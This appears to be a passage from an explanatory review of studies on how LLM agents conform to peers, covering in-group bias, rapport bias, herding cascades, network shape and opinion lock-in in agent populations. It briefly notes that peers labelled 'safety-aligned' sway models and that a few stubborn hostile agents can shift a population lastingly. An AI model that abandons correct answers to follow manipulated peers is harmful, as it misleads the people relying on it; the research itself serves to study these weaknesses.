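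The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The agents read lyrics, while people listened to music, and they recommended songs instead of downloading them. The researchers did not run a matching experiment with people, so they treat the human results only as a rough benchmark. Each population of agents consisted of copies of one model. Even without counts, the agents' recommendations were more concentrated than people's downloads (average Gini coefficient 0.45, against 0.19).

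The experiment did not reward the agents for accuracy, and copying may not have been a mistake. An agent that has to recommend songs to others could reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what others like. Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment. The researchers expect them to herd less on simple tasks, but not necessarily on harder tasks, or when agents can argue with each other or have an incentive to conform.

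### Peers from the same group

The Music Lab agents saw only anonymous totals. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on who their peers are. They gave 12 models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no information about the peers, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3 percent of the time.

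The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group. The groups were "blue" and "green" in one version, AI assistants and humans in another, and two families of models in a third. In some trials an eighth participant, an ally, gave the right answer. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three versions.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
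|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Like people, the models followed their own group more and the other group less, but the increase for their own group was small. In a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues used as a comparison, people's conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority came from their own group and fell to 8 percent when it came from another.

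Models resisted a wrong majority most when the labels were meaningless. Models labelled "blue" followed a wrong "green" majority only 4.2 percent of the time. The exception was a human majority, which models followed 11.8 percent of the time, a rate not significantly different from that for a majority without labels. The models may have learned in training to defer to people, or may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

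The ally results differ most from human behaviour. In Asch's experiments, one correct ally removed most of the conformity. For these models, an ally from the majority's group made no significant difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and an outsider gave the right answer, the model became more likely to answer incorrectly.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3 to 6.7 percent and removed most of the group effects. Labels describing the peers' reliability still had a strong effect without such reasoning. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time if its members were "safety-aligned" and 6.2 percent if they were not, although such a label is easy to fake.

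The majority was wrong in every trial, so the experiment measures influence but doesn't show whether favouring one's own group makes answers worse overall. The same preference would have helped if the group had been right.

### Peers that have agreed before

People usually trust friends because of shared experience, not labels. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built KAIROS to test this kind of trust. It simulates a quiz in which a model is shown the questions from earlier rounds, along with its own and its peers' answers. The peers agreed with the model in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of those rounds. In the current round, each peer supports or opposes the model's answer. The researchers first recorded each model's answer when alone and its confidence, then based the peers' answers on both.

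A later paper by most of the same researchers, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, calls the resulting effect "rapport bias". The paper found that a model's conformity depended on how much its peers had agreed with it before, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

How often a peer has agreed with a model is a poor guide to the peer's accuracy when the model is often wrong. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, a peer that is always right will agree with it 60 percent of the time, while a peer that copies its answers will agree 100 percent of the time. A model that trusts peers based on agreement will therefore trust the copier more, although the copier adds no information. Ann's trust graph had the same problem when she upvoted people who shared her belief about the food supplement.

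In the 2025 experiments, models generally lost more right answers because of their peers than they gained. Song and colleagues also trained models by showing them peers' answers and rewarding them for answering correctly. This produced the best overall accuracy, but it widened the gap between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy among peers. The training had improved the models' own answers more than their judgement of other agents.

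### Do peers mislead more than they correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both effects in the same experiment. Four small models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw answers from six simulated peers and then answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When all six of a model's peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of initially right answers that became wrong rose 47 points, from 15.6 to 62.9 percent. When all six gave the right answer, the share of initially wrong answers that became right rose 19 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

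The baseline makes this contrast look larger than it is. The right answer already had three votes there and no wrong answer had more than one, so the peers were already helping. Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly gives 62.9 percent against 51.5, a gap of 11 points. The four models also behaved very differently:

| Model | Right answers lost to unanimous wrong peers | Wrong answers fixed by unanimous right peers |
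|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18% | 5% |

Qwen followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and Gemma hardly ever did. The remaining gap may partly reflect difficulty, since the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, and reasons could have helped a model understand its mistake.

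Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly alone, and that correct peers never mislead it. Such peers then improve its accuracy on average only if they are right at least 65 percent of the time, because unanimous right peers add 0.4 × 51.5 = 20.6 points and unanimous wrong peers subtract 0.6 × 62.9 = 37.7 points. Peers that make the same mistakes as the model would need to be right even more often, because they would rarely be right on the questions it gets wrong alone.

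The experiment also gave some peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the titled peers all gave one answer and the other peers all gave another, so adding titles also increased the number of peers supporting the titled answer from one, a minority, to five, a majority. A single title in the baseline condition is a cleaner test, and it raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6 to 20.6 percent.

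When peers were unanimously wrong, step-by-step reasoning cut the share of right answers lost from 64 to 36.5 percent, but it also made models less willing to accept correct answers from peers. Soffer and colleagues could not have seen this drawback, because the majorities in their study were never right. Hussain and Nielbo's comparison of 23 models, summarised in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found the same trade-off for most remedies. Reasoning made models both more resistant to wrong answers and more open to correct ones when they could work out the answer, but not on two other sets of questions, one of which tests factual recall.

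### The shape of the network

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. In some groups, a central agent collected the others' judgements and decided. In others, each agent exchanged judgements with two to six neighbours in a ring over several rounds.

A preset formula then combined each agent's judgement with those of its neighbours:

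score = (α p<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> + (1 − α) Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>) / (α p<sub>i</sub> + (1 − α) Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>)

Here y is 1 if an agent labels the claim false and 0 if the agent labels it true, p is the agent's stated confidence, and α is the weight on the agent's own view. A score of at least 0.5 counts as "false".

With α at 0.75, groups of GPT-4o agents were right 79 percent of the time when each agent had two neighbours and 85 percent when each had six. The groups with six neighbours also reached agreement faster, in 3.4 rounds rather than 5.1. A single GPT-4o agent was right 70 percent of the time. More connections helped on average, unlike in Dasaratha and He's experiment, where people guessed only once and in order. But agents in denser groups were also more often highly confident in wrong answers.

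The formula itself accounts for some of this. If all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75, an agent with two neighbours keeps 60 percent of the weight for itself, so they cannot outweigh it even if both disagree. With six neighbours, it keeps a third, and five who disagree can outweigh it. The experiment shows how groups behave under this rule, but they may behave differently if agents decide for themselves how to weigh each other's answers.

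Central agents agreed more often with agents running on the same model. For example, a central GPT-4o agent agreed with 87 percent of the judgements from other GPT-4o agents and 74 percent of those from GPT-3.5 agents. Han and colleagues call this a bias towards similar peers, but two copies of a model would tend to agree even if neither influenced the other, as friends with the same tastes do.

### Populations that get stuck

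When agents can keep changing their minds, an early majority could either fade or persist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In each population of 50 agents, one agent at a time saw all the others' current opinions and chose a side. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

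If m is the lead of the first opinion, running from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everyone does), the chance that an agent chooses that opinion is close to

P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for the first opinion. The curve is S-shaped, like the one for smoothly growing influence in Gelastopoulos and colleagues' theory. A population can get stuck on the opinion it does not prefer if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

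√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

With β = 2, this limit is 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent at an even split chooses the preferred opinion 69 percent of the time, and a population that starts evenly split will usually adopt that opinion. But if nearly everyone starts with the other opinion, about 94 percent will continue to hold it for a long time. If h is 0.3, an agent at an even split chooses the preferred opinion 77 percent of the time, and the population moves to that opinion wherever it starts.

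For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a population can get stuck, compared with 60 percent for a Gemini model and 30 percent for a ChatGPT model. Simulations that started with 95 percent of agents on the wrong side mostly confirmed these predictions. The results also depended on the topic, as Gemma populations always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels but could get stuck on either side of a question about gender and biological sex.

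De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, the remaining agents stayed on the new side. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents could cause such a lasting shift, but this example used 35 alongside 50 ordinary agents. "Misalignment" here means only that a group ends up opposing the side it would choose from an even start, and these opinions have no right answer to check the group's choice against.

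### Do larger models stop correcting each other?

The Music Lab repetition suggests that better models are less prone to herding. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that larger models are more prone to it. They had one model play four roles, including a risk manager and a consumer advocate, that decided in turn on 5,760 invented loan applications. Each role was shown the decisions and reasons of those before it.

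With a model of 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the roles agreed about 90 percent of the time, and the paper reports an "error correction" rate of 20 percent. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the roles agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the error correction rate was below 0.1 percent. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the first role's decision passes unchanged to the later roles.

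Neither figure proves this alone. The paper does not define error correction, and a low rate could mean that the first role made few errors. Four copies of a capable model may also agree because they read the same application in the same way. The effect of order is better evidence. The 70-billion-parameter model approved between 71.5 and 93.2 percent of applications depending on the order of the roles. Order would hardly have mattered if the roles had agreed 99.9 percent of the time without influencing each other, so earlier roles do seem to have swayed later ones in many cases.

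The same test contradicts the claim that influence grows with model size. Depending on the order, approval ranged from 36.4 to 95.4 percent for the small model, a spread of 59 points, compared with 22 points for the larger one. The weaker effect of order in the larger model fits the trend in the Music Lab repetition.

Size also differs from capability. The large models in the loan study date from 2024 and were not reasoning models, while most of the models that herded least in the Music Lab repetition were. In that repetition, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model diverged more than any other model when agents saw only counts, and followed its own preferences less than the 12-billion-parameter version.

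The tasks also differ, since Music Lab agents saw a number, while each role in the loan study read the earlier roles' arguments. A larger model may write more convincing arguments. To separate persuasion from agreement, researchers would have to record each role's decision before it sees the others' and count how many decisions then change.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) recorded answers before and after groups of three agents discussed a logic puzzle. They compared these groups with 500 human group chats about similar puzzles. The table covers groups whose agents all used the same model.

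| Group | Members who began wrong and ended right | Members who began right and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39% | 12% |

The larger models did correct errors here, so it is not generally true that large models almost never do. But size did not predict how well they did. The 14-billion-parameter model fixed more wrong answers than the 32-billion-parameter one, and gpt-oss-20b was by far the best at keeping right answers.

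Tak and colleagues also found that agents followed majorities more than people did, settled on an answer earlier and were less likely to mention a card that only one member had picked. But human groups did no better than agents when only one member began with the right answer. In groups of three agents with one correct member, the group's final average score was lower than that member's initial score in 46 to 51 percent of runs. The same happened in 53 to 79 percent of human groups with one correct member, although there were fewer than 100 such groups.
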